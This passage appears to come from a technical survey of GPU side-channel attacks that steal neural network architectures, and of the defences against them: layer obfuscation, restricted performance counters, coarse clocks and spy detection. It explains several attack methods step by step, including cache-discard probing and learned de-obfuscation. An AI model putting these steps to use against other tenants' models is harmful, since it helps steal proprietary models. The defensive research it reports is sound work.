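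- Widen the layer. A new output, c, copies a, and the next layer shares a's weight between the two: 1a + 4b + 1c = 14.
- Deepen the network. An extra layer multiplies a and b by 1 and passes them on. Applying ReLU a second time has no effect.
- Add a side branch. An extra layer whose weights are all zero outputs two zeros, and the network adds them to a and b.

The same changes work on convolutional layers. The owner can also change which operations share a kernel. Compilers such as *TVM* (2018) normally fuse an activation function with the layer before it, so that one kernel computes both without storing the intermediate result. Turning fusion off for selected layers adds kernels to the trace.

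The table applies these changes to the earlier example of a layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels. The latency column gives the range measured in *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) on single convolutional layers of various sizes.

| Change | Weights the GPU reads | Extra latency for the layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 288 KB | None |
| Split the outputs in two | 144 + 144 KB | 21–27% |
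| Split the outputs in four | 4 × 72 KB | 38–49% |
| Turn fusion off | 288 KB | 14–15% |
| Add a layer that passes data on (1 × 1 filters) | 288 + 64 KB | 39–89% |
| Add a side branch of zeros (3 × 3 filters) | 288 + 576 KB | 70–130% |

Widening the output by a quarter would raise the layer's weights to 360 KB and make the next layer a quarter larger. Padding each filter with zeros to 5 × 5 would raise the original layer's weights to 800 KB.

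An optimising compiler may undo some of these changes. TVM, for example, can compute constant expressions in advance and evaluate duplicated expressions only once, so the owner should check that the changes remain after compilation. The NeurObfuscator paper's formula for a pass-through convolution has its ones and zeros swapped. The filter linking each channel to itself needs a 1 at its centre, and every other weight must be 0.

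### Choosing different kernels

A GPU can compute the same layer with many kernels, which divide the data into tiles of different sizes and so differ in running time and memory traffic. Li and colleagues first let TVM's automatic tuner choose the kernel, but it produced the same tiling after 200, 400 and 800 trials. They then forced one tile dimension at a time to 1. One of the three resulting kernels changed the trace with little overhead, while another greatly increased memory reads and running time.

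The security company Mindgard found a larger benefit from ordinary tuning. Its paper *Compilation as defense* reports that 500 trials with the same tuner cut the fidelity of DeepSniffer, an earlier extraction attack, by up to about 43%. The models included ResNet18 and RoBERTa, a small language model.

An unfamiliar compiler probably protects a model only until the attacker trains an attack model on networks compiled the same way. The attack models in NeurObfuscator were trained on traces with fused layers, and with cache data they still recovered the architectures of unaltered networks almost perfectly. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) also used electromagnetic measurements of a Jetson Nano to extract the architectures of networks optimised by NVIDIA's TensorRT.

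### NeurObfuscator

NeurObfuscator uses a genetic algorithm to choose which layers to change. It starts with 16 random combinations of changes, runs each altered network and measures how inaccurately a set of attack models reconstructs its architecture. A combination scores well if the attack error is high and the latency is close to the owner's budget. The algorithm keeps the best half, then recombines and randomly modifies them. The scores level off after about 20 generations.

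The attack models were recurrent neural networks trained on traces of 6,000 random networks for each of two image sizes. Li and colleagues scored them by layer error rate, which is one minus layer sequence accuracy. They tested the attacks on VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 on a GTX 1660 with small CIFAR-10 images, and on VGG-19, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 on an RTX 3090 with larger ImageNet images. The traces came from NVIDIA's profiler, so the attacker had clean measurements of running time, memory traffic and cache use.

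On ResNet-18, the attacker's error rose from nearly 0 to 2.44, while latency increased by 2%. An error of 2.44 corresponds to about 44 edits in a list of 18 layers.

An error of 2.44 protects the owner no better than an error of 1, because an attacker can get an error of exactly 1 by submitting an empty list. The higher error means only that the attacker trusted a bad reading.

The 2% budget also seems too small for 44 real changes. If ResNet-18 had 18 equally slow layers, 2% of its running time would be 36% of one layer's, not quite enough for a single four-way split. Layers differ in running time, and the search can choose changes that add little, but much of the error probably came from running the attack models on unfamiliar traces. The search looked for such weaknesses, and Li and colleagues then scored the result with the same attack models. An attacker who trained new models on altered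 networks might do much better.

A separate search found changes that disguised layer sizes. In one layer of VGG-19, these changes added 2% latency and led the attacker to infer 207 input and 93 output channels instead of the actual 64 and 128. This attacker had not retrained either.

### NeuroUnlock and ReDLock

Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroUnlock*, showed that an attacker can learn to reverse the changes. The attacker needs a copy of the defender's tool, which is easy to get in this case because Li and colleagues published their code. The attack has four steps:

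1. The attacker generates 2,000 random networks and alters each one with the tool.
2. The attacker runs the altered networks on the victim's type of GPU and recovers a layer list from each trace with an ordinary extraction attack.
3. A translation model, of a kind developed for human languages, learns to turn each recovered list into the original one.
4. The attacker recovers a list from the victim's trace and has the model translate it.

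On an RTX 2080 Ti, this lowered the attacker's average error from 0.62 to 0.20 on 200 random networks that the model had not seen. On VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, the average error fell from 0.64 to 0.31, which raised layer sequence accuracy from 36% to 69%. The study does not report a blind-guess score, so some of the improvement may come from patterns the model learned about typical networks.

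NeurObfuscator did worse here than in its own paper. The altered networks took 37% longer to run on average, and the attacker's error before translation was only 0.64.

Ahmadi and colleagues propose a replacement, ReDLock, which changes the network at random. At each layer, it has a 50% chance of splitting the layer, then a 50% chance of deepening it, then a 50% chance of adding a side branch. It produces 20 versions of the network and keeps the one that an extraction attack reconstructs least accurately. The attacker's error on the four known networks was 0.74, and NeuroUnlock lowered it only to 0.64. But the modified networks took about twice as long to run.

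ReDLock's three kinds of change still leave recognisable traces, which a stronger model might learn to detect one layer at a time.

An attacker who can read the weights has an easier task because zeros, copies and pass-through layers stand out. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026) identifies and removes dummy neurons in networks such as ResNet and DenseNet. The paper concerns proof of ownership rather than side channels, but someone probing an unencrypted PCIe bus could use the same approach, so the owner should also encrypt transfers.

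### DNN-Alias

NeurObfuscator searches for networks that fool particular attack models. *DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) tries to make all the layers look alike, so that no attack can tell them apart. Its genetic algorithm also uses 16 candidates and about 20 generations, but minimises the standard deviation of each kernel's running time, memory reads and memory writes.

DNN-Alias was tested on the same four networks and type of GPU as NeuroUnlock. Without a defence, the attacker's average error was 0.05. With DNN-Alias, it rose to 1.7 for a latency budget of 20% and 1.96 for 60%. On 700 random networks with the 20% budget, the error ranged from 0.3 to 3.5, so some networks got little protection.

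| Defence | Extra latency | Attacker's error | Error after NeuroUnlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 37% | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| ReDLock | About 100% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| DNN-Alias | Budgets of 20% and 60% | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The DNN-Alias paper's introduction gives slightly different averages, 2 and 1.1. Neither version specifies whether the translation model was trained on networks altered by DNN-Alias. If it was trained only on networks altered by NeurObfuscator, 0.9 is not an adaptive attacker's error.

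The study found that the altered networks actually differed from the originals by only 0.1 on average, so at least 1.7 of the 1.8 must come from the attacker misreading what the GPU ran. The attack models were trained on random networks without the defence, so retraining them is the obvious next test.

The layers did not become identical, either. In ResNet-20, the standard deviation of running time fell by 32%, but standard deviation can fall even when layers remain just as easy to tell apart. Suppose two layers take 100 and 300 units of time, and the owner splits each in half. The kernels now take 50, 50, 150 and 150 units, and the standard deviation drops from 141 to 58, but the second layer's kernels still take three times as long as the first's. The coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation by the mean, would be a better target.

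As printed, the search formula minimizes the standard deviation multiplied by the squared distance from the latency budget. Any network that exactly meets the budget therefore gets the best possible score, zero, however uneven its layers are.

### What a wrong architecture is worth

An attacker who wants a working model cares about its accuracy rather than how many edits separate it from the original. Both studies by Ahmadi and colleagues measured accuracy by training stolen versions of VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. The original design reached about 70%. The design that the attacker misread from NeurObfuscator's trace stayed near 10%, no better than guessing among the dataset's ten classes, but the design recovered with NeuroUnlock came within 1.4% of the original. With DNN-Alias, the misread design also failed to train, and the version from NeuroUnlock ended about 10% below the original.

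However, DNN-Alias's altered network trained just as well as the original, so a thief who reads its trace correctly would get a useful design without having to undo the changes.

Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022), in *ObfuNAS*, address the problem that an altered design can train to higher accuracy than the original. In one of their examples, the original design reaches 77.2% accuracy and an altered version, trained from scratch, reaches 93.02%. They assume that the thief extracts the altered design perfectly, and their tool searches for changes that make this design train badly. The owner's copy keeps its accuracy because the owner sets the extra weights by hand.

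An evolutionary search picks the altered design with the lowest trained accuracy within a limit on computation. Besides enlarging layers, it can replace average pooling with an equivalent convolution, or add a shortcut and multiply its data by zero. The thief's training has no reason to keep that zero, so the shortcut interferes with learning. Zhou and colleagues took accuracies from existing collections of networks and did not measure any GPU traces. These are some of their results without a limit on computation:

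| Network and dataset | Owner's accuracy | Thief's accuracy | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101, small (CIFAR-10) | 84.61% | 82.65% | 0% |
| NAS-Bench-101, medium (CIFAR-10) | 89.63% | 87.02% | 14% |
| NAS-Bench-101, large (CIFAR-10) | 93.67% | 92.94% | 0% |
| NAS-Bench-301, smallest (CIFAR-10) | 92.86% | 91.74% | 50% |
| AlphaNet A0 (ImageNet) | 77.78% | 77.41% | 31% |
| AlphaNet A6 (ImageNet) | 80.82% | 80.85% | 12% |

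At best, the tool lowers the thief's result by 2.6 percentage points. It has almost no effect on the thief's results for the ImageNet networks, though in these tests it could only enlarge layers. A thief could also delete a suspicious shortcut and retrain the network, which the study does not address.

An attacker may not need to know the victim's architecture to train an accurate substitute. *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2024) trained substitutes on a victim's answers to 20,000 queries. When the victim was VGG-16 or VGG-19, substitutes based on four different architectures reached between 83% and 94% of its accuracy. Those based on ResNet-101 did at least as well as those based on the victim's own architecture. An earlier study, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), found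 a larger loss of accuracy when the substitute was simpler or more complex than the victim.

Lee and colleagues found that the size of the input image mattered much more. When the victim expected images 128 pixels wide, a substitute built for 32 pixels reached as little as 13% of the victim's accuracy, compared with 88% for one built for the right size in the same test. They suggest hiding the input size by adding dummy rows and columns to the first layer, but did not test this.

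Thieves can also use a substitute model to craft images that fool the victim model. In the NeuroUnlock study, these images fooled the victim, VGG-11, 98% of the time when the thief had the original design, 0.3% with the misread design, and 75% with the design NeuroUnlock recovered. But images made with ResNet-34, a public network, worked 88% of the time, so a thief who tried a few public networks would have done better than NeuroUnlock without using the side channel.

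These results weaken the case for hiding a conventional image network. The case is stronger if the architecture itself gives the owner an advantage, such as high accuracy for little computation. Owners worried about theft of the whole model need a different defence. *Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues) adds layers that make a stolen copy perform badly while authorised users still get correct answers, but the method requires trusted hardware alongside the GPU.

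### Language models

All the tests of NeurObfuscator, ReDLock and DNN-Alias used image networks. Ahmadi and colleagues left transformers, the design behind current language models, to future work. Nobody appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that applies these changes to a large language model and retrains the attacker.

Some of the changes transfer easily, such as splitting matrix multiplications, which an owner can do in any network. Deepening is harder because many language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, and applying these twice changes the result. The owner can leave out the second activation or, as Zhou and colleagues did for AlphaNet, replace it with a function that does similar arithmetic but returns its input unchanged.

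Repetition also helps the spy, because if the owner alters only three of a model's 32 identical blocks, the other 29 still show the original design. The owner therefore has to alter every block. In a model with 14 GB of weights, adding a 4,096 × 4,096 pass-through layer to each block, at 2 bytes per weight, would add about 1.07 GB, or 8%, and the GPU would have to read those extra weights for every token. Splitting layers avoids the extra weights but adds kernel launches, whereas the defence against the memory-barrier leak calls for fewer, longer kernels.

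The exact layer sizes may not matter much to the thief. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used power and temperature readings from an NVIDIA A40 to infer how many layers and attention heads a transformer had. They then built a substitute for a small translation model and tried three guesses for the size of its feed-forward layers, which the readings had not revealed. The three versions scored between 93.08 and 93.53 on a measure of similarity in meaning.

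Chaudhuri and colleagues propose, but did not test, a defence that prepares several smaller versions of a model and chooses one at random for each inference. The versions would give similar rather than identical answers, and all of them would take up memory. A spy who watched enough requests could also sort the traces into groups and study each version separately.

### Page migration

None of these studies measured page faults or migrations, so the effect on UMProbe is unknown. The weight sizes in the first table give some idea of what would happen.

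Splitting a layer breaks one 288 KB transfer into smaller ones, but a spy can add up their sizes. The total for the whole network barely changes, so it remains a good signal for fingerprinting. Turning off fusion might not affect page movement, because an in-place activation touches no new memory.

Adding layers changes the sizes and the total, but the extra weights must also cross the link. At the 1.3 GB/s that Yang and Jog measured for encrypted migration, a side branch of zeros would raise the layer's encryption time from 0.23 to 0.68 ms. The latency budgets in these studies do not include this extra time. If the owner loads all the weights in advance, the delay occurs only at start-up, and the changes then mainly affect what a spy learns from timing and cache use.

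An owner with several models could use the same techniques against fingerprinting by enlarging them to one common architecture. Suppose one model has 12 layers and another has 16. The owner could widen and deepen the smaller one until both run the same list of layers with the same sizes, so that even a retrained attacker would find little in the layer trace to tell them apart. The smaller model would then run as slowly as the larger one and use as much memory. This defense is untested, and the owner would have to confirm that both models use the same kernels, since a compiler might handle their weights differently.

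## Restricting timers and performance counters

An operator can also make the network's memory activity harder to measure without changing it. Attackers on a shared GPU have relied on timers and on performance counters, which record events such as cache misses. Restricting these tools uses no bandwidth and requires no change to the model, but developers need them to find out why their programs are slow.

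### The 2018 attack and NVIDIA's response

*Rendered Insecure* (2018) showed that an ordinary program could use counters to spy on another program on the same GPU. *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) extended that work and described an attack on a small neural network. The spy program could read counters only for its own kernels, but these were enough because its count of cache misses rose when the victim's data pushed the spy's data out of a cache.

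The spy ran several hundred kernels in a row alongside the victim, which was training a network with between 64 and 65,536 neurons in its input layer. The best classifier used the spy's counter readings to identify the size of that layer with 88.6% precision. If each size tested was double the last, there were 11 sizes, and a blind guess would be right 9% of the time. The attack recovered only this one property of a simple network and did not identify its sequence of layers.

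NVIDIA rated the problem 2.2 out of 10 for severity, which counts as low, and released updated drivers in February 2019. Windows users had to take steps beyond updating to restrict access to the counters, according to the release notes quoted in a forum post, *Latest Nvidia Drivers Patch Security Vulnerabilities*.

### Leaky DNN and control of the driver

Leaky DNN, published in 2020, used performance counters against a victim that took turns with the spy on one GPU. Each time the victim ran, it replaced some of the spy's cached data, so the spy's kernels ran less efficiently on their next turn. According to Wang and Oswald, the spy measured this effect with the counters and used it to recover the network's layers and design settings. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe the signal as delays when the GPU switches between programs. Blocking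 access to the counters would stop the attack Wang and Oswald describe, but a spy could still try to time the delays directly.

Leaky DNN got around NVIDIA's restriction by using an older driver. Anyone who administers a driver can replace it or change its settings, so the restriction works only if the spy does not control the driver. Tenants in containers normally use the host's driver. NVIDIA says that profiling from a container works only if the administrator enables it on the host or starts the container with extra privileges.

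A tenant with a virtual machine may administer a separate guest driver. In *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, Kambli (2026) shows customers of the cloud provider Crusoe how to reopen the counters by changing the driver's configuration. This is fairly safe if the customer has a whole GPU, although NVLink counters could still reveal traffic between other GPUs, as in *NVBleed*. On a shared GPU, the host has to enforce the restriction. The operator can test this by installing an old driver in a guest and trying to read the counters.

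### NVIDIA's current settings

The counters are still closed to ordinary users by default. On Linux, only root and users with the broad administrative privilege CAP_SYS_ADMIN can access them, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 9. Known Issues*. On Windows, only administrators can, according to NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*. Since driver version R565 for Linux, a narrower privilege, CAP_PERFMON, also gives access.

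Version R610 introduced three permissions that an administrator can grant to individual users or groups:

| Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| profiler-context | Profiling within the user's own GPU context |
| profiler-device | The same, plus profiling at the level of the whole device |
| trace-device | Hardware tracing at the level of the whole device |

The first permission covers only the user's own programs, but it was enough for the 2018 attack. Gu and colleagues also detected a neighbour's memory barriers by profiling their own program in a separate MIG instance. An operator should therefore not give any of the three permissions to tenants who distrust each other.

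The new permissions also make a machine harder to audit. If the older driver setting NVreg_RestrictProfilingToAdminUsers is 0, every user still has full access regardless of the new permissions. If it is 1, ordinary users need an administrator to grant them one of the new permissions. The driver's status flag reflects only the older setting, so it can show "restricted" on a machine where some ordinary users can profile. The operator also has to check the permissions on the device files that represent the three new privileges.

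Restricting performance counters to administrators stops other developers from using NVIDIA's main profiling tools, including Nsight Compute. They can profile their programs on a machine they don't share, but this won't reproduce slowdowns that other tenants cause in production.

### Slower and less precise readings

Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested partial restrictions on a function that reports how much GPU memory is free. Ordinary programs could call it repeatedly and observe a recognisable series of changes for each website a browser displayed. The researchers limited how often a spy program could call the function, rounded the values it returned, and retrained the website classifier for each setting. The results below are for 50 websites, where a random guess is right 2% of the time.

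| Restriction | Attacker's precision |
|---|---|
| Two readings per second | About 40% |
| Answers rounded to 8 MB | About 7% |
| Answers rounded to 4 MB, with a limit on readings | About 4% |

Without restrictions, precision was about 90% on a larger set of 200 websites. Rounding worked well because web pages use little GPU memory. For example, a password box on Facebook took only 1 MB, which disappears when the function rounds to 8 MB.

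Language models are far larger. One with 14 GB of weights and another with 16 GB differ by about 250 units of 8 MB, so a spy could still distinguish them as they load. To hide this difference, the function would have to report only the memory in the caller's own fixed share. Naghibijouybari and colleagues expect similar limits to work for performance counters but did not test this.

### The clocks available to a spy

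A spy without counters can measure time instead, using several clocks:

| Clock | What it measures | Drawback for the spy |
|---|---|---|
| GPU cycle register | Clock cycles during a kernel | Its speed changes, and it can stop during other programs' turns |
| CUDA event timer | Time between two points in a program's queue of GPU work, in steps of 0.5 microseconds (µs) | It cannot time individual memory accesses inside a kernel |
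| CPU clock | Time as measured by the program that launches the kernels | It includes launch and driver delays |
| Browser timestamps | Time as measured by a web page | Browsers have made them less precise |

Changes in the GPU's clock speed make the cycle register less reliable for timing memory reads. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Invalidate+Compare*, found that an RTX 3080 varies its clock speed between 210 and 2,100 MHz. At top speed, reading data from the L2 cache takes about 530 cycles. At about 550 MHz, a read that misses the cache takes roughly the same number, so a spy who ignores the clock speed can confuse the two.

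No single party controls all these clocks. A kernel reads the cycle register with an ordinary GPU instruction, so NVIDIA would have to change that clock. A hypervisor can intercept some reads of the CPU clock, but this slows down programs that check the time often. Browser makers control the timestamps available to web pages. Kim and colleagues found that their attack on time slicing could not work from JavaScript in practice.

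One suggested defense for native programs is to limit the CUDA event timer. A spy could then try timing the same work with the CPU clock. Launching a kernel normally takes microseconds, but the turns this attack measures last up to about 2 ms, so the less precise clock might be good enough.

### What a coarse clock hides

Suppose a clock advances only once every 100 µs, and a spy wants to measure an extra delay of 10 µs. If the measured operation starts at a random point between ticks, the delay pushes its end past another tick 10% of the time. In 1,000 repeats, about 100 readings are one tick higher than they would be without the delay, which raises the average by about 10 µs.

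For an operation that takes 10 µs in total, each reading is either 0 or 100 µs. The standard error of the average is:

100 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000) = 0.95 µs

After 1,000 repeats, the spy can estimate the duration of a 10 µs operation to within about 1 µs. With random jitter with a standard deviation of 100 µs added to each reading, the spy needs about 12 times as many repeats for the same precision.

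Jitter is more useful against a spy who synchronises with the ticks. This spy waits for a tick, runs the operation, and counts how many times an empty loop runs before the next tick. If the loop normally runs 1,000 times between ticks and now runs 900 times, the operation took about 10 µs. The spy needs one measurement instead of 1,000. Jitter prevents this by varying the interval between ticks, so the spy no longer knows how long the interval was.

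A coarse clock does little to hide longer events. The encryption delays for layers with 1,152 KB and 4,608 KB of weights are 0.91 and 3.63 ms, or about 9 and 36 ticks, so a spy who can measure them can distinguish the layers in a single run. Without encryption, the transfers take 24 and 94 µs on a 50 GB/s link, and about ten repeats would usually be enough to tell them apart.

Coarse clocks work best when the spy cannot repeat a measurement. In the TLB attack by Jin and colleagues, checking an entry reloads it, so the spy cannot time the same miss twice. If a miss adds 400 cycles, or 0.27 µs on a 1.5 GHz GPU, it takes about 375 consecutive misses to fill one 100 µs tick. The spy could time large groups of entries to estimate how many had changed, but would struggle to identify which ones. A rough total might still help with fingerprinting.

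How much a coarse clock hinders developers depends on what they are measuring. With 100 µs ticks, they can still compare two kernels that take 20 and 22 µs by timing 1,000 consecutive runs of each, which gives about 200 and 220 ticks. But they would miss a single run in 1,000 that takes 60 µs instead of 20, and such rare delays matter for services that guarantee a maximum response time.

### Measuring without a clock

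A spy can replace a clock with a counting thread, which adds 1 to a shared number as fast as it can. Another thread reads the number before and after a memory access, and the difference shows how long the access took. An operator cannot easily forbid this because many ordinary programs use threads that share memory. Naghibijouybari and colleagues cite an earlier keystroke attack that used such a counter in JavaScript, where browsers restrict the normal clock.

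Kim and colleagues report that counting threads on Ada Lovelace GPUs pause during other programs' turns, as the cycle register does. A counting thread on the GPU therefore can't measure how long a victim's turn lasted. A thread on the CPU would keep running, but the delay in communicating with the GPU would make it less precise.

Other attacks do not measure time at all. In PAGE404, Nazaraliyev and colleagues count how many memory accesses the spy makes before a page moves. *Invalidate+Compare* uses an instruction called discard, which NVIDIA introduced with its Ampere generation. Discard removes data from the L2 cache without first saving any changes to GPU memory. The attack uses it to find out which of the spy's data the victim has pushed out of the cache:

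1. The spy fills part of the L2 cache with its own data. The GPU's memory holds a 0 for each item, and the spy changes the cached copy to 1.
2. The victim takes its turn. Whenever the victim's data displaces one of the spy's items, the GPU saves that item's new value, 1, to memory.
3. The spy runs discard on every item, deleting any copies still in the cache.
4. The spy reads the items back from memory. A 1 means that the victim displaced the item, and a 0 means that it stayed in the cache until the spy discarded it.

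The number of 1s in each part of the cache shows how heavily the victim used it. Knowing only whether a part was used would reveal little, because nearly every part has some activity during a typical turn.

Zhang and colleagues used the attack to identify websites and to recover typing on a virtual keyboard, but did not demonstrate it on neural networks. They reported the attack to NVIDIA, which acknowledged their work. Changing the discard instruction to save modified data first would make every item read 1 and stop this version of the attack. But programs use discard to avoid saving data they no longer need, so the change would remove the instruction's main benefit.

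The next table gives the likely effect of each restriction on attacks by another tenant. The last column is a prediction based on how the attacks work, not a test result.

| What the spy measures | Effect of closing the counters | Effect of a 100 µs clock |
|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Blocks the attack if the spy cannot change the driver | Little |
| Delays caused by memory barriers | None on the version that uses timing | Slows the attack unless the spy uses a counting thread |
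| Individual TLB misses | None | Hides which entries changed unless the spy uses a counting thread |
| Lengths of the victim's turns | None | Blurs short turns |
| Memory accesses before a page moves | None | None |
| Values saved from the L2 cache | None | None |

Blocking tenants' access to performance counters is worthwhile, particularly against attacks such as InferNet, in which Anwar and colleagues identified models from summary profiles alone. Coarsening the clocks is harder to justify on a GPU where tenants can run their own native code, because they can build a precise timer themselves.

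### Detecting a spy

An operator who cannot prevent these measurements can look for the unusual activity they cause. GPUGuard, a 2019 defence by Xu and colleagues, detects suspicious contention and divides the resources inside each SM between the suspected spy and the victim. According to Naghibijouybari and colleagues, this eliminates channels based on contention. Programs can share resources until GPUGuard detects suspicious contention, but the division helps only when both programs run on the same SM, as they can under MPS.

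Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) built *ShadowScope*, which compares a program's counters with a recording of its normal behaviour. It inserts a short marker kernel before and after each of the program's kernels so that it can compare one kernel at a time. They tested it on a V100 and an RTX 4060 with four attacks: buffer overflows, corrupted memory, deliberate slowdowns, and an attack that changes a model's execution to make its predictions worse.

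In controlled conditions, ShadowScope detected up to 100% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate as low as 0%. A version that adds hardware to the GPU detected two main classes of attack and increased running time by 4.6% on average.

All of these attacks interfere with the victim. A spy who only measures small delays may barely change the victim's counters, so the results do not show that ShadowScope would detect architecture extraction. ShadowScope's software version also needs access to performance counters, which NVIDIA disables in confidential mode.

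A spy who could detect the markers could more easily find where each layer begins. In a test with AlexNet, the markers divided the recorded trace into individual layers, and they can also encode details such as input size. They add kernel launches too, and Hopper GPUs leak the number of launches between MIG instances. GPT-Neo, which makes about 19,000 launches per inference, would need another 38,000 for its markers.

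Even a small false-alarm rate can overwhelm an operator, because spies are presumably rare. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 jobs a day, one of which is a spy, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises about 100 false alarms for each real one. To show that the rate is low enough, the operator needs to test the detector on many harmless jobs. Even if 100 such tests produce no alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

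### Spies in another MIG partition

As with PAGE404, a detector in the victim's MIG instance may miss a spy in another instance. NVIDIA's profiling interface can measure only kernels in the profiler's own context, so the victim can notice the spy only through its effects. One of the clearest effects is a rise in the victim's cache misses, which MIG prevents by giving each instance a separate L2 cache.

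Memory barriers cross the boundary, but they come mainly from busy programs rather than the spy program, so a detector based on them would mostly flag harmless programs.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest host-level monitoring. An operator with a recent Linux driver can support this by granting the profiler-device permission to a single monitoring account while keeping the counters closed to tenants. The operator would need to check that this account can monitor activity in every MIG instance.

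Tenants can also look for unusual TLB misses without counters, by timing reads from their own pages once a program has warmed up and checking whether they have become slower. Under vGPU, a spy who refills the TLB before each of the victim's turns would cause many misses at the start of the turn. A harmless neighbour with a large data set could do the same, so the tenant would need to learn what is normal for that GPU. This method needs a precise clock, so an operator who makes clocks coarser for everyone also makes it harder for tenants to detect spies.

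The detector has to work quickly. The memory-barrier attack identified language models from three-second traces, and PAGE404 used 48-second traces, so an alarm after a minute would come too late to stop either. After an alarm, the operator should move the suspected spy to another GPU and leave the victim running, because restarting the victim would expose its loading pattern again.
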